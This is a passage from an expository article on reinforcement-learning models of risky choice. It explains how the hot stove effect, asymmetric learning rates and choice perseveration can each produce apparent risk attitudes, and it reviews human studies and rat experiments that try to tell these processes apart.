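After a gamble that pays 10, u changes sign and the expected number is 1/x. Each outcome follows half of all gambles, so the long-run ratio of safe to risky choices is

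(x + 1/x) / 2

This ratio is 1 when x = 1 and greater than 1 for any other positive x. Since x = 1 whenever u = 0, stickiness alone does not create a preference for the safe option in the long run. But it increases the bias from sampling, as the table shows for u = 1 (β = 0.2).

| φ | Safe choices after a 0 | Safe choices after a 10 | Safe share | Safe share with feedback on both options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
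| −1 | 1.76 | 0.57 | 54% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 61% | 50% |
| 1 | 4.19 | 0.24 | 69% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.67 | 0.18 | 75% | 50% |
| Very large | 7.39 | 0.14 | 79% | 50% |

At φ = 2, the agent switches to the safe option only 27% of the time after the gamble pays 0. But when it switches, it stays away from the gamble for 21 rounds on average, still believing that the gamble pays 0. Without stickiness, it would switch 73% of the time but return after fewer than four rounds on average. The share of safe choices cannot exceed 79%, because x is at most e^(2u), or 7.39.

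Someone who knew β but assumed that the agent had a fixed preference and no stickiness would infer from these shares a certainty equivalent of 2.8 points at φ = 0 and about −0.4 at φ = 2. The second figure is lower than the gamble's worst outcome. Correcting the share for stickiness, but not for learning, would raise it only to 1.9. The agent is risk neutral, so its true certainty equivalent is 5.

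Feedback on both options removes the bias without making the agent less sticky. The agent learns what the gamble would have paid even when it takes the sure 5, so its estimate no longer becomes outdated. In every round, the estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 10, whatever the agent chose before. The agent is therefore as likely to repeat a safe choice as to repeat a gamble. At φ = 2 and u = 1, both probabilities are 84%, and the long-run share of safe choices is 50%.

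Slower learning weakens the bias because one bad outcome changes the estimate less. With β = 0.2, no stickiness and α = 0.2 instead of 1, the safe share is only 51%. With β = 1, it is 78%, since an agent that responds strongly to small differences avoids the gamble for longer when its estimate is low. The gamble's estimate, averaged over all the times the agent gambles, is exactly 5 in both cases, so the caution comes entirely from how long the agent waits before updating a low estimate.

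### Experiments on sampling and feedback

People's choices show some signs of the hot stove effect, but other tendencies can hide it. In an experiment by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, 48 people chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points, while the other gave 4 points 80% of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. People saw only the result of the button they pressed. The hot stove effect should have pushed them towards the sure 3, but they took the gamble in 63% of rounds. The usual explanation is that people rely on small samples of past outcomes, and most such samples contain few zeros or none.

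In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency*, Fujikawa (2009) repeated the experiment with 42 students in Kyoto, who took the gamble only 48% of the time. He also repeated a problem in which the gamble paid 32 points with 10% probability, again for an average of 3.2. In this problem, both the hot stove effect and reliance on small samples favor the sure 3 points. People took the gamble in 28% of rounds in the original experiment and 22% in Kyoto. Fujikawa concludes that the hot stove effect matters as much as reliance on small samples, but the two groups were tested separately, so the gap between them could have other causes.

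The individual results are more informative than the averages. In the first problem, eight of the 42 students took the gamble in fewer than 5% of rounds. Three of them tried it exactly once in 400 rounds, which is consistent with a single bad outcome having put them off. Two others never tried it, so a bad outcome can't explain their caution. They may have just repeated their first choice. These two students made almost the same number of safe choices as the three who tried the gamble once, so a count of safe choices barely distinguishes them.

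Showing people the payoff they missed is a more direct test. Denrell's 2007 theory implies that this information increases risk taking, and he reports that experiments are consistent with this. The result fits the worked example, though seeing a missed prize may also make people regret their caution.

The hot stove effect also predicts that people will take fewer risks as they gain experience, because each gamble makes it more likely that they have had a bad outcome. The web page *Hot Stove Effect* cites a 2010 study by Erev and colleagues as support. A fixed risk attitude would not by itself produce this decline.

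The effect may be weaker when payoffs change over time. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert (2009) report two experiments in which the chances of a good payoff depended on a hidden state that changed between rounds. The typical participant did not become risk averse. This may be because a bad outcome soon becomes out of date, which gives people a reason to try the gamble again.

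Biele and colleagues also found that people were more likely to gamble after a losing gamble than after a safe choice, a pattern they call inertia. Learning from the last outcome alone can't easily explain this. Without stickiness, the agent in the worked example (u = 1) would gamble 27% of the time after a losing gamble and 32% after a safe choice. With φ = 2, the figures would be 73% and 5%. However, differences between people could produce the same pattern in pooled data, because habitual gamblers would supply most of the choices after a losing gamble and cautious people most of the choices after a safe one.

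The participants were also more likely to repeat a gamble after a win than after a loss, so they responded to outcomes as well as tending to stay with their last choice. Biele and colleagues could describe all of these results with a model that has no separate stickiness term. In their model, people base each choice on a small sample of past experiences from similar situations.

### Learning more from bad surprises

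Asymmetric learning can make an agent cautious even if it sees every outcome of the gamble. Suppose the agent uses a learning rate of α+ when an outcome is better than expected and α− when it is worse. For the gamble between 0 and 10, the average upward step is ½·α+(10 − Q) and the average downward step is ½·α−·Q. The estimate fluctuates around the point where the two are equal:

Q = 10·α+ / (α+ + α−)

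With α+ = 0.2 and α− = 0.3, this is 4 points. An agent that learned the gamble's value this way would be indifferent, on average, between the gamble and a sure 4 points, so 4 is its certainty equivalent. If it chooses freely and sees only the payoffs of its own choices, it will look even more cautious, because it also avoids the gamble for longer when its estimate is low.

This caution differs from that produced by a curved utility function. If both payoffs rise by 100 points, the asymmetric learner's certainty equivalent rises from 4 to 104, so its risk premium is still 1 point. For an agent with u(x) = √x, the premium falls from 2.5 points to about 0.06. The asymmetric learner is also more cautious about small gambles. It values a gamble between 4 and 6 at 4.8, a premium of 0.2, compared with 0.05 for the √x agent. Its premium shrinks in proportion to the spread of the payoffs, whereas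 under Pratt's approximation the premium for a smooth utility function shrinks in proportion to their variance.

Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier published a learning rule of this kind in 2002. Yael Niv and colleagues tested it on people in 2012, using pictures whose payoffs had the same average but different variances. According to the review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, they compared three learning models: a standard one, one with curved utility, and one with separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors. The model with separate rates fitted best, and people who avoided risk had higher learning rates for negative errors. Niv and colleagues also recorded prediction-error signals in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in learning from reward, and could use them to work out the values that people had learned.

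Arkadir, Radulescu and colleagues (2016) later used the same task in *DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans* to study patients with DYT1 dystonia, a rare genetic disorder that causes abnormal muscle contractions. In rodents with the mutation, the brain connections thought to support learning from reward strengthen too easily and weaken too little. The researchers therefore expected patients to learn relatively more from good surprises and to take more risks than healthy people.

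The study included 13 patients and 13 controls matched for age and sex. Each participant learned by trial and error what four symbols paid: a sure 0¢, a sure 5¢, a sure 10¢, or a gamble with equal chances of 0¢ and 10¢. The main task had 300 rounds, of which 60 offered a choice between the sure 5¢ and the gamble. In another 28, the gamble was the only option, and in 40 more, the alternative to it was a sure 0¢. Participants therefore kept seeing the gamble's outcomes even if they preferred the sure 5¢, which should have weakened the hot stove effect. The symbols appeared at random on the left or right, so position bias could not explain a preference for one of them.

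Patients chose the gamble over the sure 5¢ in 44% of rounds and controls in 25%, and patients with more severe symptoms took more risks. Both groups gambled more often when the gamble had last paid 10¢ than when it had last paid 0¢, so the patients weren't choosing at random. Arkadir and colleagues measured the asymmetry as κ = (α+ − α−)/(α+ + α−), which averaged −0.05 for patients and −0.34 for controls. Putting these averages into the formula above gives certainty equivalents of about 4.75¢ and 3.3¢. Even the patients were slightly cautious, so the disorder seems to bring people closer to risk neutrality rather than make them risk seeking.

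The evidence that asymmetric learning caused the difference is weaker. The asymmetric model fitted significantly better than the standard one for 16 of the 26 participants. It also fitted better than the curved-utility model for 15, though its advantage was significant across the whole group on a one-tailed test. A win-stay lose-shift model fitted much worse for 25. None of the models included perseveration. By the last quarter of the task, the controls' choices no longer depended clearly on what the gamble had last paid. Arkadir and colleagues suggest that the controls' learning rates may have fallen with experience, but a growing habit of choosing the sure 5¢ could have had the same effect.

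### Does learned caution count as a risk attitude?

Researchers disagree about whether to call this kind of caution risk aversion. Haupt and Narayanan call an algorithm risk averse if, in the long run, it favors the less risky of two options with the same average payoff, whether or not anyone designed it to. Denrell and March instead present the hot stove effect as an alternative to explanations based on risk aversion.

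The definition based on choices works well for predicting what an agent will do in the same setting, but less well for predicting how it will respond to a better gamble. If the random option paid slightly more on average than the sure one, the ε-greedy algorithm would eventually settle on it, so this "perfectly risk-averse" algorithm has no risk premium in the long run. The asymmetric learner, whose certainty equivalent for a gamble averaging 5 is 4, would keep favoring a sure 4.5 over that gamble, however long it played.

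Feedback on both options also separates the two learners, because it removes the last-outcome learner's caution but not that of the asymmetric learner, which still gives too much weight to bad surprises. The case for counting asymmetric learning as a risk attitude is therefore stronger, since it makes the agent accept a lower average payoff to avoid variable outcomes.

The asymmetric learner may be cautious only because it underestimates the gamble's average payoff. An agent with u(x) = √x, by contrast, can know that the gamble averages 5 points and still prefer a sure 4. If someone told the asymmetric learner the odds, it might take the gamble immediately, because its learning rates would no longer matter. Its caution might then apply only to gambles it has learned about from experience. The students in Ludvig and Spetch's study also behaved differently when gambles were described to them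 than when they learned about them from experience.

An agent could also learn the average and the spread of payoffs separately, and then be attracted to spread at some times and put off by it at others. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues, in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* (2021), tested this idea with four pictures that paid an average of either 60 or 40 points, with either a large or a small spread. Seeing two 60-point pictures is a pleasant surprise, because the average over all four is 50, and seeing two 40-point pictures is a disappointment. In their model, the attraction of an option is

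Q + tanh(ωδ)·S

where S is the learned spread, δ is the surprise on seeing the options, and ω sets how strongly surprise affects the choice. The tanh function keeps the weight on S between −1 and 1. If this weight is 0.1 after a pleasant surprise, an option with a spread of 16 gets a bonus of 1.6 points and one with a spread of 4 gets 0.4. After a disappointment of the same size, the bonuses become penalties.

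People took more risks after pleasant surprises than after disappointments, and the difference grew as they learned how much the pictures paid. Moeller and colleagues report that neither curved utility nor changing learning rates could explain this pattern. In such a task, the same person can look risk seeking in one round and risk averse in the next, so a single certainty equivalent would not describe their choices in either round.

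## How repetition is mistaken for asymmetric learning

Researchers estimate α+ and α− by finding the learning rates that make an agent's choices most probable. Suppose an agent learns equally from good and bad surprises but repeats its choices regardless of reward. If the model has no term for perseveration, the fit tends to put α+ above α−, so the agent seems to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. Since unequal learning rates imply a risk attitude, researchers can also attribute to the agent a risk attitude it doesn't have.

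### How stickiness turns into a learning bias

Suppose an agent chooses between two machines that each give 0 or 10 points with equal chance. It has α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, values both machines at 5 points, and plays machine A. If A gives 10, its estimate for A rises to 7 and the log-odds of playing A again are 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. If A gives 0, the estimate falls to 3 and the log-odds are 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 = −0.5. The agent therefore repeats its choice 82% of the time after a win and 38% of the time after a loss.

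A model without stickiness and with a single learning rate can't match this, because a win and a loss produce prediction errors of the same size, so the two log-odds would be equal and opposite. Suppose instead that the model has two learning rates, α+ = 0.6 for wins and α− = 0.2 for losses. The estimate then rises to 8 after a win and falls to 4 after a loss. The log-odds are again 1.5 and −0.5, so the asymmetric learner and the sticky agent behave identically after a single choice.

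They begin to differ if A is played twice. The table shows how likely each agent is to play A a third time.

| Payoffs from A | Sticky agent | Asymmetric learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10, then 10 | 89% | 89% |
| 10, then 0 | 52% | 67% |
| 0, then 10 | 71% | 79% |
| 0, then 0 | 25% | 29% |

The asymmetric learner is more likely to repeat a choice after a loss if the loss followed a win, because the win raised its estimate more than the loss lowered it. The sticky agent adds the same bonus of 0.5 for repeating its last choice, whatever the outcome. These differences are small, so it takes many rounds to tell the two agents apart. A choice trace would shrink some of the differences, because it also builds up over several choices.

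Kentaro Katahira described the problem in his 2018 paper *The statistical structures of reinforcement learning with asymmetric value updates*. When he simulated perseverating agents and fitted a model with two learning rates but no perseveration, the estimated learning rates were unequal.

### Putting both processes in one model

The obvious remedy is a hybrid model with both asymmetric learning and perseveration. Sugawara and Katahira first tested it on simulated agents. When they fitted the wrong model, perseverating agents seemed to learn asymmetrically, and asymmetric learners seemed to perseverate. The hybrid model largely corrected both errors.

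They then fitted the models to their web experiment, in which people chose between pairs of options with different chances of reward. With partial feedback and no perseveration term, α+ was clearly higher than α−. The difference shrank but remained significant when the model included plain stickiness, and disappeared when it included a gradual choice trace. Plain stickiness covers only the last choice, so any longer-lasting tendency to repeat can still affect the estimated learning rates.

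With full feedback, the bias takes a slightly different form. An agent with a confirmation bias learns more from outcomes that support its choice, such as a good payoff from the option it took or a bad one from the option it rejected. This bias also disappeared once the model had a gradual trace. Sugawara and Katahira then reanalyzed two published data sets that had seemed to show asymmetric learning, and confirmed it in only one.

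In *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri (2023) used more data and found more support for a confirmation bias. He reanalyzed nine experiments from four papers, including Sugawara and Katahira's, with 363 people and 126,192 choices in total. Adding a gradual trace to the model significantly reduced the confirmation bias, but the bias remained significant in most of the experiments and in the pooled data. He concluded that it is a robust feature of human learning.

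### False bias in the hybrid model

Palminteri's conclusion relies on the hybrid model attributing repetition to the right cause. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, tested whether it does, using data from the same four papers, divided into ten experiments. They first posted the work as a preprint on 17 September 2025. The second version, which has a new subtitle, is also a preprint, so peer reviewers may not have checked the results.

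Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted each participant's choices with a model that allowed perseveration but had only one learning rate. They then used the fitted parameters to simulate 1,001 data sets per participant, with the same number of rounds and the same payoffs as the original experiment. The simulated agents perseverated about as much as people seemed to, but by construction they learned equally from good and bad surprises, so a sound method should have found no learning bias in them.

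Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted the hybrid model to the simulated choices, using the same procedure as the earlier studies. They found a false absolute bias (α+ − α−) in nine of the ten experiments. The normalised bias, (α+ − α−)/(α+ + α−), was falsely positive in all ten. The hybrid model also underestimated φ. The fitted learning rates captured part of the agents' perseveration, even though the model represents perseveration separately.

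Fitting the hybrid model to simulated agents with a real confirmation bias and no perseveration did not produce the opposite error, a false finding of perseveration. Sugawara and Katahira's simulations had not revealed the false bias, but they covered only one task design and a few sets of parameters.

### How assumptions about φ add to the bias

Some of the false bias comes from the fitting procedure. The earlier studies used maximum a posteriori estimation, which balances how well parameter values explain the choices against how probable those values are under a prior distribution. The prior for φ was a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives values of 2.43 or more a probability below 1%. But Vidal-Perez and colleagues estimated an average φ of 2.43 in one of the ten experiments when they fitted the model without priors.

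A prior like this pulls φ towards zero, especially when there are few data. If the choices alone gave an estimate for φ of 2.43 with a standard error of 0.5, and the errors were roughly normal, the prior would reduce the estimate to 2.43 / (1 + 0.5²), or about 1.94. The model would then predict too little repetition unless another parameter compensated, as a difference between α+ and α− can.

To measure the effect, Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated agents from the hybrid model with known parameters, then tried to recover those parameters. With the priors, the estimates were on average 0.29 too low for φ and 0.031 too high for α+ − α−. With maximum likelihood estimation, which uses no priors, they were 0.13 too low for φ and 0.013 too low for α+ − α−. But maximum likelihood still produced a small false bias in favour of good outcomes for the symmetric perseverating agents.

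### Why more data helps slowly

Maximum likelihood estimates are only guaranteed to be accurate when there is a lot of data. To find out how much is enough, Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated a symmetric perseverating agent in sessions of 96 rounds, with up to 100 sessions per data set and 4,000 data sets of each length. The false bias fell quickly at first but remained significant until about 7,000 rounds, or 73 sessions. With the priors, it remained significant until about 100,000 rounds. The ten experiments they reanalyzed had between 96 and 720 rounds per person.

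The figure of 7,000 depends partly on the number of simulated data sets. With 4,000 data sets, even a tiny average error is statistically significant, and with more, the figure would have been higher. In a real experiment, other sources of error would hide such a small bias long before that point. Recruiting more people makes the average estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

The size of the error depends on how much a person perseverates. A positive φ produces a strong false bias in favour of good outcomes, while a negative φ produces a much weaker one in the other direction. The errors therefore don't cancel out in a mixed group. In a simulated population with an average φ of −1, meaning a slight overall tendency to alternate, the hybrid model still gave an average α+ − α− of 0.04.

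Mistaking repetition for asymmetric learning can mislead researchers who compare groups. Vidal-Perez and colleagues give the example of an earlier study, which found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learn less from bad outcomes. If these patients perseverate more than other people, fitting the hybrid model would yield the same difference even if their learning were normal.

### Testing against a false bias of the expected size

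Since the false bias is hard to remove, Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose estimating how large it should be and checking whether the measured bias is larger. Their test is a parametric bootstrap, which compares the real result with results from simulated data in which the effect is absent. It uses maximum likelihood throughout and has four steps:

1. Fit each participant with the model that has perseveration and one learning rate.
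2. Simulate 1,001 data sets from each participant's parameters, and fit the hybrid model to every one. For 50 participants, this gives 50,050 estimates of the false bias.
3. Draw as many of these estimates as there were participants, average them, and repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count how often the average false bias is at least as large as the bias measured in the real participants. This share is the p-value.

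Two of the ten experiments come from Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), two from Palminteri and colleagues (2017), four from Chambon and colleagues (2020) and two from Sugawara and Katahira. The last two columns of the table show whether the measured bias was significantly larger than the expected false bias.

| Experiment | People | Choices per person | Feedback | Absolute bias | Normalised bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
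| Lefebvre 1 | 50 | 96 | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Lefebvre 2 | 35 | 96 | Partial | Yes | No |
| Palminteri 1 | 20 | 192 | Partial | No | No |
| Palminteri 2 | 20 | 192 | Full | Yes | Yes |
| Chambon 1 | 24 | 720 | Partial | No | Yes |
| Chambon 2 | 24 | 640 | Full | Yes | No |
| Chambon 3 | 30 | 360 | Partial | No | No |
| Chambon 4 | 20 | 600 | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Sugawara and Katahira 1 | 143 | 192 | Partial | No | No |
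| Sugawara and Katahira 2 | 143 | 192 | Full | No | No |

After the correction, five of the ten experiments show a significant absolute bias and four show a significant normalised bias, compared with six and eight under the hybrid model with the usual priors. The correction therefore matters much more for the normalised bias, which determines the implied risk attitude. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues pooled all ten experiments, both measures were significant (p < 0.001), so perseveration of this kind does not account for the whole bias. Their pooled estimate of α+ − α− was around 0.1.

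Small samples, which can hide a real effect, don't explain all the failures. The two largest experiments, with 143 people each, show no significant bias on either measure. One of them used the same reward probabilities and full feedback as Palminteri's second experiment, which found a bias on both measures with only 20 people. The participants or the setting may make a difference.

The test may also miss some real biases. Its first step fits a model without asymmetry, and Sugawara and Katahira showed that this inflates φ when people do learn asymmetrically. The simulated agents would then perseverate too much and produce too large a false bias, making the real one harder to detect. The usual priors cause the opposite error. They shrink φ in the first step, so the simulated agents perseverate too little and the test finds asymmetric learning in data that contain none. With maximum likelihood,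 the test did not have this problem.

Even with maximum likelihood, the test only applies to groups. It can show that people learn asymmetrically on average, but it doesn't correct any one person's learning rates.

### Behaviour that was supposed to reveal the bias

Researchers have also looked for choice patterns that only asymmetric learning would produce. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022) proposed three in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, and Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated each in blocks of 24 rounds.

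Two of the patterns do not distinguish asymmetric learning from perseveration. Asymmetric learners come to favour one of two equally good machines, because an early win counts for more than the losses that follow. They are also slow to switch when a good machine and a bad one swap payoffs. Symmetric learners that perseverate show both patterns too.

The remaining pattern concerns choices between a sure 0 points and a gamble that wins or loses 1 point with equal chance. A strong bias towards good outcomes makes agents prefer the gamble, whereas perseveration makes them prefer the sure option. A preference for the gamble would therefore be evidence that perseveration is not the only cause, though it could also come from an ordinary taste for risk. In the simulations, this preference appeared only when the bias was larger than the pooled estimate of about 0.1. Agents with a smaller bias preferred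 the sure option, and perseveration could hide even a larger bias.

Katahira proposed using a statistical pattern instead, which the earlier table illustrates. For the sticky agent, the first payoff changes the log-odds of playing A a third time by 1.2, whatever the second payoff was. For the asymmetric learner, it changes them by 0.8 if the second payoff was 10 and by 1.6 if it was 0, because a good outcome reduces the influence of earlier payoffs more than a bad one does. This difference appears as a negative interaction between the last two rewards in a regression that predicts whether the agent repeats its choice.

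The example starts from equal estimates and no earlier choices, which is rarely true in an experiment. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated the task Katahira had used, in which the payoffs reversed several times. Agents with a positive φ did not produce the interaction, but those with a negative φ did. In simulations of an ordinary task with reward chances of 25% and 75%, the interaction appeared at every level of perseveration tested.

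They propose a new task that would avoid these problems. It has four options, whose payoffs follow normal distributions:

| Option | Average payoff | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| High, variable | 2 | 1 |
| High, steady | 2 | 0.5 |
| Low, variable | 1 | 1 |
| Low, steady | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first phase, people choose 50 times between the high variable option and the low steady one, and 50 times between the high steady option and the low variable one. They see both payoffs every time. In the second phase, they choose between the two high options and between the two low ones, without feedback.

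People with a confirmation bias will mostly have chosen the high options and learned more from those options' best payoffs, so the variable high option will seem better than the steady one. They will mostly have rejected the low options and learned more from those options' worst payoffs, so the steady low option will seem better than the variable one. A risk seeker would favour the variable option in both pairs. A symmetric learner that perseverates should have no preference in either pair, because it has chosen the two options in each pair about equally often.

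So far, this is only a prediction from simulations, and the effect may be hard to detect in people. With learning rates of 0.45 and 0.35, whose difference matches the pooled bias of 0.1, the high variable option would seem only about 0.06 points better than the steady one. At the β of 2.21 that Vidal-Perez and colleagues use in their simulations, a person would choose it about 52–53% of the time.

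### Perseveration or noise

All these analyses assume that perseveration is a real process. In *An Examination of Perseveration Terms in Reinforcement Learning Models*, Worthy, Cornwall and Don asked whether perseveration terms merely help a model fit noise. They simulated learners with no perseveration, and in half of the data sets they added random noise to the learners' estimates in each round. Models with a perseveration term fitted the data better, especially with added noise, but generally recovered the other parameters less well. Worthy and colleagues suggest that simpler models may better predict behaviour in new settings.

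A good fit from a model with a perseveration term is therefore weak evidence that a person perseverates, because an extra parameter can always absorb some of the noise. Other processes can also be mistaken for perseveration. Vidal-Perez and colleagues mention that learning rates may fall as a task becomes familiar, and that people may lower their opinion of the rejected option whenever the chosen one does well. But if a person does perseverate, leaving the term out will distort the estimated learning rates.

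Better evidence comes from people who keep choosing an option that rarely rewards them. In *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, Sugawara and Katahira (2022) had 148 people repeatedly choose between animated characters shown in pairs and try to make the characters like them. In one pair, the character a person chose first reacted well only 10% of the time from then on, while the other did so 50% of the time. Some participants still chose the less responsive character in more than half of the rounds.

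Asymmetric learning can't easily explain the pursuit of unresponsive characters. If a good reaction counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, a learner with α+ nine times as large as α− would value the unresponsive character at 0.5 and the other at 0.9, provided it tried both often enough. In simulations, a higher φ accounted for the pursuit of unresponsive characters, and the participants who pursued them had higher fitted φ.

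These participants also rated the unresponsive characters as more attractive afterwards than before. Repeating a choice may therefore raise the value of the chosen option. If so, repetition and preference are not fully separate processes. The simple models leave out this possibility because their choice trace never changes Q.

### When each process is useful

Another way to judge whether the two processes are real is to ask whether agents would benefit from them. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri let simulated agents evolve. Each agent had its own α+, α−, β, τ and φ, and chose between two options for 160 rounds. In each generation of 1,000 agents, the 50 that chose the better option least often died out, and the 50 that chose it most often left two copies each. They ran the simulation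 100 times for each environment, with 200 generations per run.

In the October 2024 preprint, when payoffs were stable, α+ evolved to be higher than α− in every run of every environment but one. In that environment, where the two options paid off 45% and 95% of the time, it did so in only 36% of runs. Hoxha and colleagues think the bias helps because it exaggerates the difference between a good option and a bad one, so the agent doesn't abandon the better option after a few unlucky outcomes.

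Perseveration evolved less reliably. A positive φ evolved in all runs when agents had 80 rounds to learn about each pair of options. It evolved in 84% of runs when one option paid off 5% of the time and the other 95%, but in none when the rates were 45% and 55%. Repetition helps once an agent has found the better option but hurts before then. When the payoffs switched between the options during the task, a positive φ never evolved, and agents tended to alternate instead. With very frequent switches, α− also became higher than α+.

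The starting values also affected what evolved. In one environment, populations that began with all five parameters at zero always evolved both a higher α+ and a positive φ, whereas populations that began with α+ above α− and no perseveration never evolved a positive φ. This suggests that asymmetric learning and perseveration have partly overlapping effects, so an agent that has one gains little from the other.

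These results make it more plausible that people have a real learning bias, but they can't show how much of the repetition in a particular experiment comes from it. They also don't show that a taste for gambles is useful, because Hoxha and colleagues rewarded agents for finding the better of two options. In a choice between a sure 5 and a gamble that averages 5, neither option is better on average.

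### What a false bias implies about risk

The normalised bias, which Arkadir and colleagues called κ, translates directly into a certainty equivalent. If we call it b, the previous section's formula for the gamble between 0 and 10 becomes

10(1 + b) / 2

An agent with b = 0 values the gamble at 5 points, one with b = 0.05 at 5.25, and one with b = 0.5 at 7.5. Wrongly estimating a positive bias therefore makes a risk-neutral agent look risk seeking.

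Vidal-Perez and colleagues do not make this derivation. It assumes that the learning rates fitted in one task also apply to the gamble, that the agent's utility is linear, and that the agent has seen enough of the gamble's outcomes for its estimate to settle around the average. It also assumes that the agent learns about the gamble only by taking it. With full feedback and a confirmation bias, the learning rates swap while the agent rejects the gamble, and its estimate moves towards 10(1 − b)/2 instead.

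The prediction can be far off, as the sticky agent from the start of this section shows. Its true certainty equivalent is 5 points, but the learning rates that reproduce its first repetition, 0.6 and 0.2, imply 7.5. Given a first choice between the gamble and a sure 7 points, the agent would gamble about 27% of the time because it has nothing to repeat, but the asymmetric model would predict 56%. Both percentages use the average estimate and β = 0.5.

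The fitted parameters and the agent's behaviour can suggest opposite risk attitudes. In Vidal-Perez and colleagues' simulation with the sure 0, perseverating agents took the gamble less often than agents that did not perseverate. This fits the earlier calculation for the last-outcome learner, in which stickiness kept the agent away from the gamble for longer after a bad result. Such an agent would look risk seeking from its learning rates in a standard bandit task and risk averse from its number of safe choices, although it is neither.

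This mismatch can be a sign of perseveration, but it doesn't prove it. In the simulations, agents with a small but real bias towards good outcomes also preferred the sure option, probably because of the hot stove effect.

None of the ten experiments offered a sure payoff, and including one could change the direction of the error. Once an agent has learned that an option always pays 5, the option produces no more prediction errors, so changing the learning rates cannot raise its value. A model without perseveration can then explain a long run of safe choices only by giving the gamble a low value, which requires a higher α−. Repeated safe choices would therefore look like risk aversion, and repeated gambles like risk seeking, even if both were due to perseveration. The models in Arkadir's study left out perseveration, so part of the healthy participants' bias of −0.34 could reflect a habit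 of taking the sure 5¢.

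## Task designs that separate the two

Repetition can be attributed to the wrong cause even when a model has its own term for perseveration. Researchers can also change the task so that a risk attitude and a tendency to repeat lead to different choices. Some of the clearest examples come from neuroscientists who want to know whether damage to a brain region changes an animal's attitude to risk or only makes it slower to switch.

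### Reversing the order of the odds

In a common rat experiment, the odds of a gamble change in steps during a session. St. Onge and Floresco (2010), in *Prefrontal Cortical Contribution to Risk-Based Decision Making*, gave rats a choice between a lever that always delivered one food pellet and a lever that delivered either four pellets or none. The chance of getting four fell from 100% to 50%, 25%, and then 12.5%. At 25%, both levers deliver one pellet on average, so a rat that wanted as much food as possible would prefer the risky lever early in the session and the sure one at the end.

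St. Onge and Floresco then injected drugs that temporarily inactivated the medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain. The rats chose the risky lever more often when the odds worsened over the session, but less often when the odds improved. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the region normally restrains risk taking.

A change in risk attitude should have shifted choices in the same direction whether the odds worsened or improved. A rat that is slow to abandon its earlier choice gambles for too long when the odds worsen and plays safe for too long when they improve, much as the sticky agent's switch point depended on whether a price list rose or fell. This slowness would look like risk seeking in an experiment with only worsening odds and like risk aversion in one with only improving odds.

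*Contributions of medial prefrontal cortex to decision making involving risk of punishment* (Orsini, Heshmati and colleagues, 2018) reports the same reversal with a mild electric shock as the risk. Rats chose between a small, safe food reward and a large one that sometimes came with a shock to the feet. Inactivating the medial prefrontal cortex made them choose the large reward more often when shocks became more likely over the session, and less often when shocks became less likely.

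When Orsini and colleagues gave rats systemic amphetamine in the same study, the rats chose the large reward less often whether shocks became more or less likely, which is what a real change in risk taking might look like. Inactivating the medial prefrontal cortex at the same time did not weaken this effect, so the drug probably acts mainly through other regions. Amphetamine injected directly into the medial prefrontal cortex reduced risky choices only when shocks became less likely. This result is harder to interpret because it matches neither a uniform shift nor a full reversal.

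In *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment*, Nishio, Kondo and colleagues (2024) propose a rival account, in which this region suppresses reward seeking by making animals less sensitive to reward. They studied mice that risked a puff of air or the loss of a reward. If inactivation simply made rewards more attractive, rats should choose the large reward more often whether the odds worsened or improved, but they did so only when the odds worsened. The account may still be right for the mice, because the species and tasks differ.

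Reversing the order does not distinguish perseveration from slow learning, since either would delay the switch. *Modulation of value-based decision making behavior* describes an attempt to separate them by fitting models to rats' choices in a task where the better option changed repeatedly. Inactivating the prelimbic cortex, the part of the medial prefrontal cortex that St. Onge and Floresco had targeted, reduced learning from both rewards and punishments. Persistence depended on two other regions, the infralimbic and medial orbital cortex. If the model separated learning from persistence correctly, St. Onge and Floresco's rats may have been learning the new odds slowly rather than perseverating.

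Well-trained rats can also learn the order of the blocks and anticipate the next change. At the start of a session, a rat has no earlier choices from that day to repeat, so if inactivation changes its choices in the first block, perseveration within the session can't be the cause. When that block delivers four pellets every time, it also involves no risk, so a change there would suggest a more basic problem, such as trouble telling large rewards from small ones.

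### Signalling the odds in every round

Rats may be slow to notice that the odds have changed, so the experimenter can signal the odds before each choice. In the "Blackjack" task, rats choose between one certain pellet and a chance of getting four. A sound at the start of each round signals whether that chance is 50%, for an average of two pellets, or 12.5%, for an average of half a pellet.

Suppose the two kinds of round are equally common and come in random order, and a risk-neutral rat has β = 1. The table shows how often the rat gambles, and how this changes if it starts to prefer risk or tends to repeat its last choice.

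| Rat | Gambles with good odds | Gambles with poor odds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral, no stickiness | 73% | 38% |
| Taste for risk that adds 1 to the log-odds of gambling | 88% | 62% |
| Risk neutral, φ = 2 | 68% | 52% |

A taste for risk raises both percentages, whereas stickiness brings them closer together, because the last choice was often a response to different odds.

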